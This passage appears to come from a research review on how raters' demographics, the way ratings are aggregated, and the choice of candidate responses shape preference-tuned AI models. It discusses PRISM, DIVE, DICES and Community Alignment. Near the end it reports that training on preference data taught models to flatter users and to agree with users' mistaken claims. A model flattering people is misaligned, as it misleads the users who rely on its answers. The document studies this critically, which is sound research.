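To find out whether a model trained on a group's ratings serves that group better, researchers would need to have Black and White participants rate responses from both models without knowing which was which. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues judged the outcome for each group by that group's own ratings, but Ali and colleagues never asked participants about the finished models. Their experiment shows that the models behaved differently, but not that liberals got a better model than conservatives or that anyone was better served by a model trained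 on their own group's ratings.

### Majority votes and lost ratings

A developer who recruits varied raters still has to decide how to handle their disagreements. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of turning the same participants' toxicity ratings into training data.

| Method | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each exchange | −0.229 |
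| Use the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only exchanges on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, which majority voting discards.

However, keeping every rating also gives the model about three times as many labels, 5,475 instead of 1,761. The averaging result suggests that the extra labels aren't the main explanation. Averaging leaves one label per exchange, as majority voting does, but still works almost as well as keeping every rating.

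But averaging erases disagreement too, since ratings of 1 and 5 have the same average as two ratings of 3. The advantage therefore seems to come from counting every rater's score rather than from showing the model that people disagreed. Majority voting did hardly better than using one person's rating, probably because there were so few raters. With about three people and five possible ratings, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. If three people rate a response 2, 3 and 5, majority voting picks one of those ratings at random, while averaging gives about 3.

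The poor result for full agreement is harder to interpret. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of exchanges, so requiring full agreement left only about 260. Ali and colleagues didn't train a model on an equally small set of other exchanges, so the shortage of data could account for most of the difference.

Besides training on a panel chosen by lottery, Sana and colleagues trained a model on everyone in PRISM, giving more weight to people the lottery was more likely to select. The weighted model consistently ranked above a model trained on the same people without these weights. Changing how much each person counts can therefore make a difference even when no ratings are added or removed.

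The rating scale also affected the results. Training reduced toxicity by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale and 0.198 with a choice between agreeing and disagreeing. However, participants used only the five-point scale, and the researchers converted those ratings to the shorter scales. They dropped the neutral ratings for the two-option version, so that model had less data as well as coarser data. People who have to choose between two options might also answer differently.

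The training algorithm made a larger difference than any of these choices. When the researchers combined the ratings for toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020.

Switching from majority voting to keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the difference in toxicity between training on women's ratings and training on men's. A developer could therefore recruit a balanced panel and still lose much of the benefit by merging the ratings through majority voting.

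### Tolerant raters and protection from harm

The toxicity results give one reason to object to weighting every group's ratings equally. Men were less likely than women to find the exchanges toxic, and models trained on men's ratings produced more toxic text. Some of the exchanges insulted women, so a developer who follows the more tolerant group's ratings may leave the people being insulted less protected.

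Ali and colleagues reply that "inclusive approaches enhance safety outcomes". Their main evidence is that keeping every rating reduced toxicity the most. But all five methods started with ratings from the same 1,095 people, so the comparison shows the effect of how ratings were combined, not of including a group that a developer had left out. When the researchers varied who did the rating, some groups' ratings led to more toxic text than others'. Including more people may still improve safety, but this experiment doesn't show that it always will.

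The conflict was small here. Training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, so even the models trained on men's ratings almost certainly became less toxic. The conflict could be larger for a group that sees nothing wrong with insults aimed at people outside the group.

Some differences between groups don't create this conflict. If Black participants find a response emotionally aware and White participants don't, the disagreement doesn't obviously leave anyone less protected from harm. Overruling the Black participants in the name of safety would repeat the exclusion that a more diverse panel is supposed to correct. Describing Black or conservative raters as generally more tolerant would also be wrong, because neither group's toxicity ratings differed significantly from its comparison group's.

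Developers could sensibly give extra weight to the people a response is about when judging whether it insults them, and let each group's own preferences guide matters such as warmth and tone. But agreement among women about toxicity was only 0.38, so a developer who deferred to women would still have to choose which women's ratings to follow. The same problem comes up with AI-generated images, which people from different groups may also judge differently.

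### Measuring who gains

In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün measured gains for each group, but with simulated people. They had a language model play 5,000 "villagers" whose ages, incomes, education and personalities followed US census data and psychological studies. For each of ten everyday worries, such as losing a job or falling out with friends, the model wrote one answer the villager would agree with and one they would reject.

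The researchers then used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on all 50,000 pairs. A language model acting as judge scored how closely the trained model's answers matched each villager's preferred answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and did the same for the original model. The gain for each villager was:

Gain = average match after training − average match before training

By their definition, training is fair if the average gain is about the same for every group.

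The gain differed most by topic, and was 0.075 lower for social problems than for financial ones. In Berber and Oğuztüzün's regression, the typical gain for financial problems was only about 0.03, so answers about social problems probably became a slightly worse match than before, although Berber and Oğuztüzün describe this as a smaller benefit. Their regression also shows that villagers rated social problems as slightly less stressful than financial ones. Berber and Oğuztüzün say instead that social problems had bothered the villagers more to begin with, which would make the result even more unfair.

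More educated villagers gained only slightly more. Each step up in education added 0.0008, so a villager with a doctorate gained about 0.006 more than one who never got past eighth grade. For social problems alone, the difference was about 0.015. With 50,000 observations, even differences this small can be statistically significant, but a user would be unlikely to notice them. Income and occupation made no significant difference, and neither did age in the main analysis.

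Llama 3 also produced the villagers' preferences in this experiment, learned from them and judged the results. Berber and Oğuztüzün found the same education pattern when they removed or shuffled the villagers' profiles in the judge's instructions, which makes it less likely that the judge's ratings simply reflected the profiles. But an educated villager's preferences are still Llama 3's prediction of what an educated person wants. The experiment is mainly useful for showing how to measure gains by group. To show who benefits, it would need real people to supply both the preferences and the final ratings.

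### Do raters' other opinions come along?

Raters might also pass on opinions they never expressed. For instance, Chilean raters who judge answers about cooking could, through their taste in wording, move a model toward Chilean views on religion. *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt by Priyank Shethia and a co-author at Stanford to detect this.

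Researchers took PRISM conversations in which participants could discuss anything, leaving out those meant to be about values or controversies. They then used DPO to train four copies of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on about 600 preference pairs from a different country (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico). Finally, they compared the copies' answers to international survey questions with those of people in the four countries.

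None of the copies matched opinion in its own raters' country reliably better than the other copies did. All four came closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, which suggests that they had kept the original model's leanings. Their styles differed slightly; for example, the American copy used more colons and the British copy more question marks. But a classifier could tell these two apart only 52.7% of the time, and its accuracy varied so much between tests that this is not meaningfully better than chance.

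This is weak evidence that such transfer doesn't happen, since the model was very small and trained on little data. LessWrong's automated filter also rejected the post under the forum's rule against text written with a language model. In another post about the study, *Do LLMs Learn Hidden Preferences from Neutral Feedback*, the researchers call it preliminary.

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects when the feedback was political. They trained pairs of identical models on the same survey questions and candidate responses, but with different simulated audiences. One audience was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other was the reverse. The simulated preferences followed real Democrats' and Republicans' answers to Pew surveys.

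The researchers then tested the models on 160 new questions that divide the two parties. The two copies of Mistral 7B chose different answers to 12.1% of the questions, compared with 20.6% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 40.9% for a small Qwen model. The researchers repeated the training five times for each model, and every time the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

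Some of these differences extended to subjects outside the training data. When the researchers removed all questions about an area such as economic policy, the two Qwen copies still differed on 34% to 40% of questions about it, depending on the prompt's wording. The effect was weaker and less consistent in the other two models.

Unlike the PRISM conversations, this feedback was about political positions, so each audience could reward its own views. The difference in results fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that preference tuning changes a model's positions mainly when the chosen and rejected responses take different positions. *BA-DPO* (2026) is further evidence that DPO can pass on raters' biases. In one of its experiments, the starting model signed its responses with names from different groups equally often, so any later favoritism had to come from the preference data. DPO picked up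 the raters' bias in every model and setting tested.

A 90/10 split is deliberately extreme, and with lighter training the Qwen and Mistral copies differed on only 3% to 4% of questions. But companies that train on feedback from their own users could end up with politically lopsided raters without planning to. Törnberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude.

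They also tested a remedy on an even smaller Qwen model, with one run per condition. As they replaced each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population, the share of questions on which the two copies differed fell from 31.9% to 3.8%. Pooling feedback this way would keep rival assistants from diverging, but it wouldn't guarantee that they served both parties equally well, because a shared model can still fit the larger group's preferences better.

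## DIVE and whose judgment of a harmful image counts

Image generators can demean people too, for example by drawing every secretary as a woman posing on a desk. Developers often decide which images are unacceptable by writing a safety policy and training raters to apply it. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked a much more varied group of people to judge images that such raters had already seen. Their dataset, DIVE, contains ratings from 637 people in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity.

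DIVE followed DICES, a text dataset of safety ratings for 1,340 conversations with a chatbot (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). Each conversation received about 70 or 120 ratings instead of the usual three to five, so the researchers could compare groups of raters.

DIVE can show whether groups rate images differently. Rastogi and colleagues didn't train an image generator on the ratings, so they can't say whether using different raters would change the generator or make it serve anyone better.

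### A thousand disputed images

The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, an open challenge in which people tried to get generators to produce harmful images from harmless-looking prompts, such as one for an elephant asleep in a pool of red paint. The researchers chose 1,000 prompt-image pairs: 450 for bias, 300 for sexual content and 250 for violence.

Five raters trained in a safety policy had already judged every pair in the challenge. For DIVE, the researchers favored pairs on which these raters and the person who submitted the image were most evenly split. In 527 of the 1,000 pairs selected, between two and four of those six people had called the image unsafe, and in another 366 only the submitter had. The policy raters had unanimously called 44% of the images in the challenge unsafe, but only 5.5% of those in DIVE.

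For the new ratings, the researchers recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific. They combined two genders, three age groups (18–27, 28–43, and 44 and over) and five ethnicities into 30 groups. Some categories are very broad. For example, "East Asian" included people from the Middle East. After the researchers removed careless raters, each group had about 21 members. Each person rated about 50 pairs, which gave every image about 32 ratings, or roughly one from each group.

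Raters scored each image from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), once for how harmful they found it themselves and once for how harmful they thought other people would find it.

| Raters | Average harm to self | Average harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latino | 0.90 | 1.32 |
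| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Aged 18–27 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Aged 28–43 | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Aged 44 and over | 0.96 | 1.27 |

### How big are the gaps?

To compare two groups, the researchers estimated the probability that a rater from one would give a higher score than an otherwise similar rater from the other when both rated images on the same topic. A probability of 0.5 means no difference. For harm to self, it was 0.55 for women over men, 0.57 for Black over white raters, and 0.503 for the youngest over the oldest.

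Even 0.57 is close to the 0.5 expected by chance. This calculation usually counts a tie as half a win for each side, so if 40% of the comparisons were ties, the Black rater would give the higher score 37% of the time and the white rater 23%. If the scores followed a bell curve, the effect size would be about 0.25, which is small by convention. All three differences were statistically significant, but with about 32,000 responses, even a trivial difference like the one for age can be significant.

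Individuals disagreed far more than groups did. Overall agreement was only 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), lower than Ali and colleagues found within groups rating text for toxicity. But the researchers had picked images hard to agree on, so people would probably agree more about a generator's everyday output.

Small gaps can still change some decisions. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, then averaged each set. They counted the images that the group would usually flag and everyone else would usually pass. For Black, Latino and South Asian raters, the count was 24 to 28 of the 450 images about bias, or 5% to 6%. White raters would usually pass 17 bias images that everyone else would usually flag. These numbers would probably be smaller for images that people disagree about less.

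A higher score doesn't always mean that a rater sees more harm. One person may use only 0 and 4 while another stays between 1 and 3, even if both rank the images in the same order. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) proposed separating these habits from real sensitivity to harm by checking whether a rater's higher scores go to images that policy raters, or the other crowd raters, also consider worse. In DIVE, Black raters gave scores of 3 or 4 most often and white raters least often, so some of the gap may come from how they used the scale.

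### Harm to you, harm to others

Raters in every group expected other people to find the images more harmful than they did themselves. The gaps between groups were also smaller when raters answered for others. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a white rater fell from 0.57 to 0.53, and the probability for women over men fell from 0.55 to 0.52. White raters' average score rose by 0.38 points and Black raters' by 0.15. Many white raters apparently recognized that an image could hurt someone even when it didn't bother them. A developer who asks only for personal reactions will therefore find more disagreement between groups than one who also asks about others.

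However, people may be poor judges of how others feel. On average, raters scored harm to others at about 1.3 and harm to themselves at just under 1. They may have exaggerated other people's reactions, or they may have been thinking of whoever would mind most.

The raters' comments support both explanations. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 5,372 comments from DIVE's raters. One rater wrote of an image showing only Black men that "maybe africans will get offended". Others worried that viewers who hadn't seen the prompt would mistake red paint for blood.

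The comments also show that some scores had little to do with values. Raters called images scary or disturbing because the generator had distorted a face, or because the image didn't match the prompt. A better generator would avoid many of these complaints, whoever did the rating. A third of the raters left no comments, while 14% left more than 20 each, so the comments mostly reflect the views of the minority who commented often.

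### Why young Black raters stood out

A group's average can hide the fact that its members disagree with one another. To find groups with a distinct shared view, Rastogi and colleagues used the group association index from *GRASP* (2023), a framework for analyzing disagreement among raters:

Index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

An index of 1 means that members agree with one another no more than with outsiders. To test whether a higher value could be due to chance, researchers shuffle the group labels many times and count how often a random group scores at least as high.

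Black raters aged 18 to 27 had the highest index, 1.39, which is their agreement with each other (0.326) divided by their agreement with everyone else (0.235). Black raters aged 28 to 43 came next with 1.29. Both groups agreed with outsiders about as much as most other groups did, so their scores were high mainly because they agreed unusually strongly with each other. Black raters aged 44 and over scored only 1.06, and all Black raters together scored 1.12.

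A developer who recruited by ethnicity alone could therefore miss a view that younger Black raters share. *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, an analysis of 101,286 ratings of chatbot conversations, also found that combinations of characteristics matter. But the index doesn't show whether a group is stricter or more lenient than others. The agreement is also "unusually strong" only in relative terms, since 0.326 is still low.

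The researchers calculated the index for 41 groups, so about two would have passed the usual test of significance by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two younger Black groups and Black raters as a whole remained significant. The evidence for the top score is also weaker than the size of DIVE suggests, because it comes from about 42 people, with roughly two of them rating each image.

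It isn't clear why younger Black raters agreed more. Prompts that mentioned an ethnicity disproportionately mentioned Black people, so Black raters may have recognized the same stereotypes. But that wouldn't explain the difference between younger and older Black raters.

### Policy-trained raters against everyone else

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same ratings, found that 25% of the images were safe according to most policy raters but unsafe according to the diverse raters. The two groups disagreed most about bias. The policy raters also flagged some violent images that the diverse raters passed, but the paper doesn't report how many.

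Automated safety filters missed much the same kind of harm as the policy raters. The policy raters flagged 24% of DIVE's images, while two filters, ShieldGemma and LlavaGuard, flagged 25% and 34%. The filters and the policy raters all passed the same 307 of the 450 bias images (68%), compared with 38% of the sexual images and 35% of the violent ones. This makes sense because blood and nudity are easy to spot, while noticing that an image of "a group of typical scientists" contains only men takes some awareness of the stereotype. A policy also may not forbid such an image.

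The 25% figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary images. The researchers left out most of the images that the policy raters had unanimously flagged, which makes those raters look more lenient than they were. In the whole challenge, the policy raters had flagged 53% of the images. The method also made the diverse raters look stricter because it used the higher of each person's two scores, so someone who found an image harmless but thought it might upset others counted as seeing harm.

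The two sets of raters also had different tasks. Policy raters answered "safe" or "unsafe" according to written rules, while the diverse raters gave their own opinions on a scale. The researchers don't know the policy raters' ages, genders or ethnicities, so they can't tell whether these raters missed bias because of who they were or because of the rules. If the rules were the cause, rewriting them might help more than recruiting new raters.

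Nor are diverse raters always stricter. In DICES, the experts labeled conversations unsafe more readily than the crowd did.

### Can demographics stand in for a viewpoint?

Rastogi and colleagues call demographics a "crucial proxy" for diverse viewpoints. Aroyo and colleagues make a similar case for DICES, arguing that people of the same background often share experiences that are hard to measure directly. Critics reply that a person's age, gender and ethnicity are very weak predictors of how that person will rate something.

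The critics are right that demographics are a poor predictor of how an individual will judge content. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, studied three text datasets, including DICES. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text, or more than 1.7% in DICES. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets that also found demographics explained only a limited part of the variation.

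Giving language models a rater's demographic profile hardly improved their predictions of whether that person would find a text offensive. On average, the models were right 58.7% of the time from the text alone and 58.9% with the profile, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that the researchers trained for the task did slightly worse with the profile.

Demographics were more useful for predicting averages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain why by dividing each rating into three parts:

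Rating = baseline for the text + shift for the rater's group + individual difference

Individual differences tend to cancel out when many people rate the same text. If their variance is σ², the variance of their average across n raters is σ²/n, which shrinks as n grows, while any shift shared by the whole group stays the same. If members of a group are 5 percentage points more likely than others to find a text offensive, knowing that someone belongs to the group helps little in predicting their rating, but among 400 members about 20 more people would be offended than among 400 other people.

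In the experiments, adding profiles reduced the average squared error in predicting the whole population's rating from 0.191 to 0.132. Some of this gain may not come from demographics. A model that sees only the text may give the same yes or no for every rater, while the population's actual rating falls between the two. Any detail that makes the model's answers vary, even an irrelevant one, could bring their average closer to that rating.

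One way to check for this is to shuffle the profiles among the raters. Cai and Zafarani (2026) tried this with ratings of hate speech in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, using a score on which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. In favorable conditions, their model scored 64.7 without profiles, 64.5 with shuffled profiles and 66.0 with the real ones, so the real profiles contained some information, though not much. They helped most when raters had mostly agreed about the training examples but disagreed about the test examples. Adding a profile to the prompt of an untrained model lowered its score in five of six comparisons.

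Much of the dispute comes from using demographics both to recruit raters and to infer what people want. Recruiting by demographics is reasonable, because a panel without Black or South Asian raters would probably approve some images that those groups tend to flag. But demographics are a poor basis for guessing what a particular user wants, or for treating one young Black woman as representative of all the others.

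### Should the people an image targets count for more?

Even on a balanced panel, the other raters can outvote the people an image insults. Suppose those people make up a tenth of the panel and give the image an average harm score of 3, while everyone else gives it 1. The overall average is 1.2, so a developer who blocks images scoring 2 or more would allow it. If the targeted group's average counted for half of the overall score, that score would be 2 and the developer would block the image.

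One argument for giving the targeted group's judgment extra weight is that its members may notice what others miss. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, cite coded language that only the targeted minority may recognize. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that differences between raters seem largest when the content concerns their own identity, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic text. Members of the targeted group also bear more of the harm if a developer gets the decision wrong.

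DIVE offers only limited support for this argument. On bias images, Black raters agreed with the policy raters more than any other ethnic group did, which suggests that they were good at spotting bias, at least by the policy's standard. But they also gave more high scores to violent images, many of which targeted nobody, so their higher scores can't all come from recognizing insults to Black people.

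In many cases, the researchers couldn't tell which raters, if any, belonged to the targeted group. The prompts mentioned Muslims, Mexican men and the Igbo of Nigeria, but the researchers sorted raters only by age, gender and broad ethnicity, and all the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. One white woman worried that an image might offend Argentinians by showing them as poor, but nobody could check whether Argentinians agreed.

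Extra weight should also be able to make a decision more lenient. One of the prompts in the sexual category was "lesbians at the club". A filter that blocked all such images might protect some viewers from sexualized pictures, but it would also block pictures of lesbians in ordinary scenes. Lesbian raters are well placed to judge whether an image is demeaning or just shows a night out.

As with text, any extra weight given to the targeted group's judgments should probably apply only to whether an image demeans them, not to gore or nudity in general. A more cautious rule would have the group's objections trigger a second review instead of an automatic block. That would avoid the need to choose an exact weight and allow for disagreement within the group.

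### How many raters are enough?

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos studied how many raters a dataset needs to show which groups are behind its polarization, meaning ratings that cluster around opposing scores. They drew samples of different sizes from four text datasets and measured how much their estimates varied. Adding raters beyond about 20 per item made little difference.

That is encouraging, since 20 raters cost far less than the 120 in part of DICES. But 20 is the total number of raters per item, not the number per group, and the figure applies to patterns across a whole dataset. Only two of the four datasets, the two parts of DICES, had many raters per item, and their results conflicted. The researchers' measure of how much Black raters contributed to polarization was slightly negative in one part and positive in the other.

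Estimating how a group would judge a single image takes many more people. If half of the group would call the image harmful, a sample of 20 members has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. About six raters of each ethnicity saw each image in DIVE, which gives a margin of about 40 points. A developer would need about 390 people from each of two groups to reliably detect a difference if 45% of one and 55% of the other would call the image harmful.

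Collecting more ratings from the same people doesn't fully solve the problem, because one person's habits affect all of their ratings. The 350-conversation part of DICES has far more ratings per item than DIVE, but after quality checks those ratings came from only 104 people, including 23 Black raters. DIVE has about 127 raters of each ethnicity, which makes it better for comparing ethnic groups' averages across many images, though it provides much less information about any single image.

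## Community Alignment and the limits of what raters are shown

Raters can choose only among the candidate responses they are shown. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one. If all four candidates offer secular comfort, a religious rater still has to pick one, and the preference data will record only which secular answer the rater chose. Recruiting more religious raters would add more votes of the same kind.

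The example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, in which Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues at Meta measured how often models leave out values that people hold, then tried to fix the problem. Bhatia and colleagues had already found that the chosen and rejected responses in two popular datasets mostly took the same position. The Meta study adds a large survey of what people would choose if the responses took different positions.

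### What people chose and what models wrote

The researchers used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride) to secular-rational values (reason, individual autonomy and acceptance of social change). The other runs from survival values to self-expression values. Survival values stress economic and physical security and tend to go with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values include gender equality, environmental protection and a say in political decisions.

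The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the country's adults on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched on race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and a request for a funny wedding toast to a groom the user once dated.

People chose among four responses. Three came from a set the researchers had selected to differ in values, with one response at each end of a dimension and one balanced. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. About 70% of the prompts concerned one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism.

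A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. The researchers averaged these scores for each person on each dimension. They then had 21 models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, write their own answers to the same prompts. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response that people had seen, and the researchers scored the result the same way. On the responses the researchers had labeled by hand, GPT-4o matched their labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension.

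People's scores varied widely within every country, but almost all of the models' English answers expressed secular-rational and self-expression values. The models' answers varied slightly more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

On everyday prompts like these, people within each of the five countries differed along the two dimensions, but the countries themselves looked much alike. A developer who built a traditional assistant for India and a secular one for France would therefore misjudge many people in both countries.

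### Where the 41% comes from

The study's best-known figure is that the models' English answers match only 41% of people's preference scores. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. If the two minimums were 0.6, for example, someone who scored 0.7 and 0.65 would count as a match, but someone who scored 0.9 and 0.55 would not. Because there is no upper limit, someone more secular than every model can also count as a match. So 41% of people have average leanings in the same region as the models', but the figure doesn't measure how many people would be happy with the models' answers.

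The figure also leaves out every case in which someone chose the default Llama response, and this happened a lot.

| Country | Share of choices that went to the default response |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

With four options, random choices would produce 25%. The researchers sensibly excluded the default because it usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression, so keeping it would have given people two options at one end of the dimension and only one at the other. But this also removed the choices on which people agreed with a standard model. When the researchers put these choices back, scores shifted toward self-expression, although a substantial share of people in every country stayed on the survival side. Including them would probably have raised the 41% too.

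The exclusion also makes individual scores unreliable. The typical American saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions and chose the default for more than half of them, which leaves five or six choices across both. Someone who picks at random among the three remaining responses to three prompts has a 15% chance of averaging 0.83 or more, and a 15% chance of averaging 0.17 or less. Each model's scores come from about 42 prompts, so they vary less by chance. So some of the contrast between varied people and uniform models comes from how the researchers measured them.

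*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that conclusions about whether models agree too much can change drastically with the baseline. A human baseline, for instance, depends on which population the researcher picks and what counts as diversity.

### Four answers from one prompt

The researchers also measured directly how often a set of four candidate responses included each value, so the case for changing the candidates doesn't depend on the 41%. Developers usually produce such a set by giving a model the same prompt several times with some randomness in its word choice. On average across the models, only 15% of these sets included a traditional response and 30% a survival-oriented one.

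A simple formula shows why asking again doesn't help much. If each response has the same probability p of being traditional, and the responses are independent, the probability that at least one of four is traditional is:

1 − (1 − p)⁴

For this to equal 15%, p must be about 4%. A rater would then have to read 23 responses to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. More randomness isn't a reliable solution either, because in the several settings the researchers tried, making the words more random didn't consistently make the values more varied.

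Their remedy is to have the model write the whole set together:

1. The developer gives one model the user's prompt, along with an instruction to "generate four responses that represent diverse values".
2. The model writes all four in a single output. It can take the earlier responses into account as it writes the later ones, so it is less likely to repeat itself.
3. The developer splits the output into four separate candidates.
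4. The rater chooses among them as usual.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because each response makes another of the same kind less likely to appear in the set. It raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented response from 30% to 53%, even though the instruction didn't mention either value.

For example, GPT-4o's four ordinary responses to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four responses together, one suggested that the user might need human contact, one offered to talk through the task, one proposed five minutes of work first, and one said that life isn't all about productivity.

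This is an easy and substantial improvement, but 40% of the sets still had no traditional response. What counts as diverse also depends on the model, so a value that it hasn't learned, or portrays badly, may still be missing. An earlier exploratory study by the same team, with about 200 people in each country, addressed this more directly by letting participants who liked none of the responses describe the one they wanted. That takes more of people's time, but it could reveal values that no model would include.

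### Can a model learn the missing values?

More varied candidates are useful only if a model learns more from them. To test whether it does, the researchers paired PRISM's opening prompts with either the original PRISM responses or sets of four responses that Llama 3.3 70B generated together. GPT-4o then simulated a rater who always favored one type of value, such as traditional values.

They tried four ways of teaching Llama models this rater's preferences. The simplest was prompting, which put ten examples of preferred responses in the model's instructions. The other three used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, either alone, followed by DPO, or followed by GRPO (a reinforcement learning method). GPT-4o then judged whether the adapted model's answers expressed the value more than the original model's. A win rate of 50% means no change. The table shows the results for the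 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

| Method | Traditional, PRISM's responses | Traditional, varied responses | Survival, PRISM's responses | Survival, varied responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 51.1% | 52.5% | 49.4% | 42.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 56.3% | 69.6% | 61.4% | 73.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 56.3% | 81.2% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 58.3% | 82.7% | 65.0% | 79.6% |

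All three training methods worked much better with the varied responses. The varied responses also helped with the values that models already favored. With DPO, the win rate rose from 52.7% to 70.1% for secular-rational values and from 63.2% to 95.8% for self-expression values.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard methods can't learn these values from ordinary candidate responses. That is a little too strong, since training on PRISM's responses reached 65% for survival values. They also say the varied responses were better for every method and value, but prompting the smaller model toward survival values worked less well with the varied responses than with PRISM's.

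PRISM's responses were short and came from older models, which might explain part of the gap. But the researchers also tested independent responses from Llama 3.3 70B, and DPO with these reached only 48.9% for traditional values and 50.9% for survival values. So the variety of responses seems to matter, not just the newer model.

The GRPO comparison is less fair. With a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, some models trained on PRISM's responses ended up answering "no" to almost everything. For the smaller model, the researchers therefore made the penalty four times as strong with PRISM's responses as with the varied ones, which may have limited how much the model learned from PRISM's. The DPO results in the table all used the same penalty, so they are better evidence.

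GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results. The researchers argue that this is acceptable because the experiment tests whether a model can learn the judge's preferences, whatever they are, and the same judge handled every set of candidates. That is fair, but a rater who always follows one value is far more consistent than a person, who also cares about accuracy and tone, so real raters would probably teach the same value more weakly. The experiment also covered only two dimensions, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't show whether varied candidates help with other kinds of preference.

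A high win rate doesn't show that people who hold a value are better served. GPT-4o's instructions linked survival values with an ethnocentric outlook and low trust, so a model could win by becoming more suspicious of foreigners. A couple worried about their pension might score high on survival values, but they need sound financial advice. A grieving Hindu may want an answer that respects their faith and gets its mourning customs right, and a more traditional tone won't guarantee that. The researchers don't recommend releasing models tuned to a single value, and nobody in the study used the adapted models.

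### What the dataset contains

The researchers then used their method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In each comparison, a person chose among four responses from Llama 3.3 70B. People explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. For the first message of a conversation, one of the four was the default response. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

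In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement over the same text, which PRISM rarely allows. The typical participant also completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM.

The raters are less representative than the survey sample. In India, 69% were men. All raters needed some English because the instructions and explanations were in English. Only 8% of the Americans and 15% of the Indians had no education beyond secondary school. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. The researchers also provide a subset of 2,215 people who roughly match their countries on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education.

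The prompts also limited what raters saw. Llama wrote the prepared prompts under instructions to avoid subjects such as politics, physical health, and mental or emotional health. This restriction would probably exclude the grieving user from the researchers' example, although raters could raise such subjects in the prompts they wrote.

### Less reward for agreeing with the user

Varied candidate responses might also affect whether preference data teaches a model to flatter people, as it did with both models trained on PRISM. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), another Meta study, used a language model to grade how far responses in three datasets agreed with the user, then compared the chosen responses with the rejected ones.

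| Dataset | Chosen response agreed more | Both agreed equally | Chosen response agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Community Alignment's raters showed almost no preference for agreement, partly because the two responses in most pairs were equally agreeable. But even when the responses differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 52% of the time, compared with 59% in the other two datasets. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the less agreeable one.

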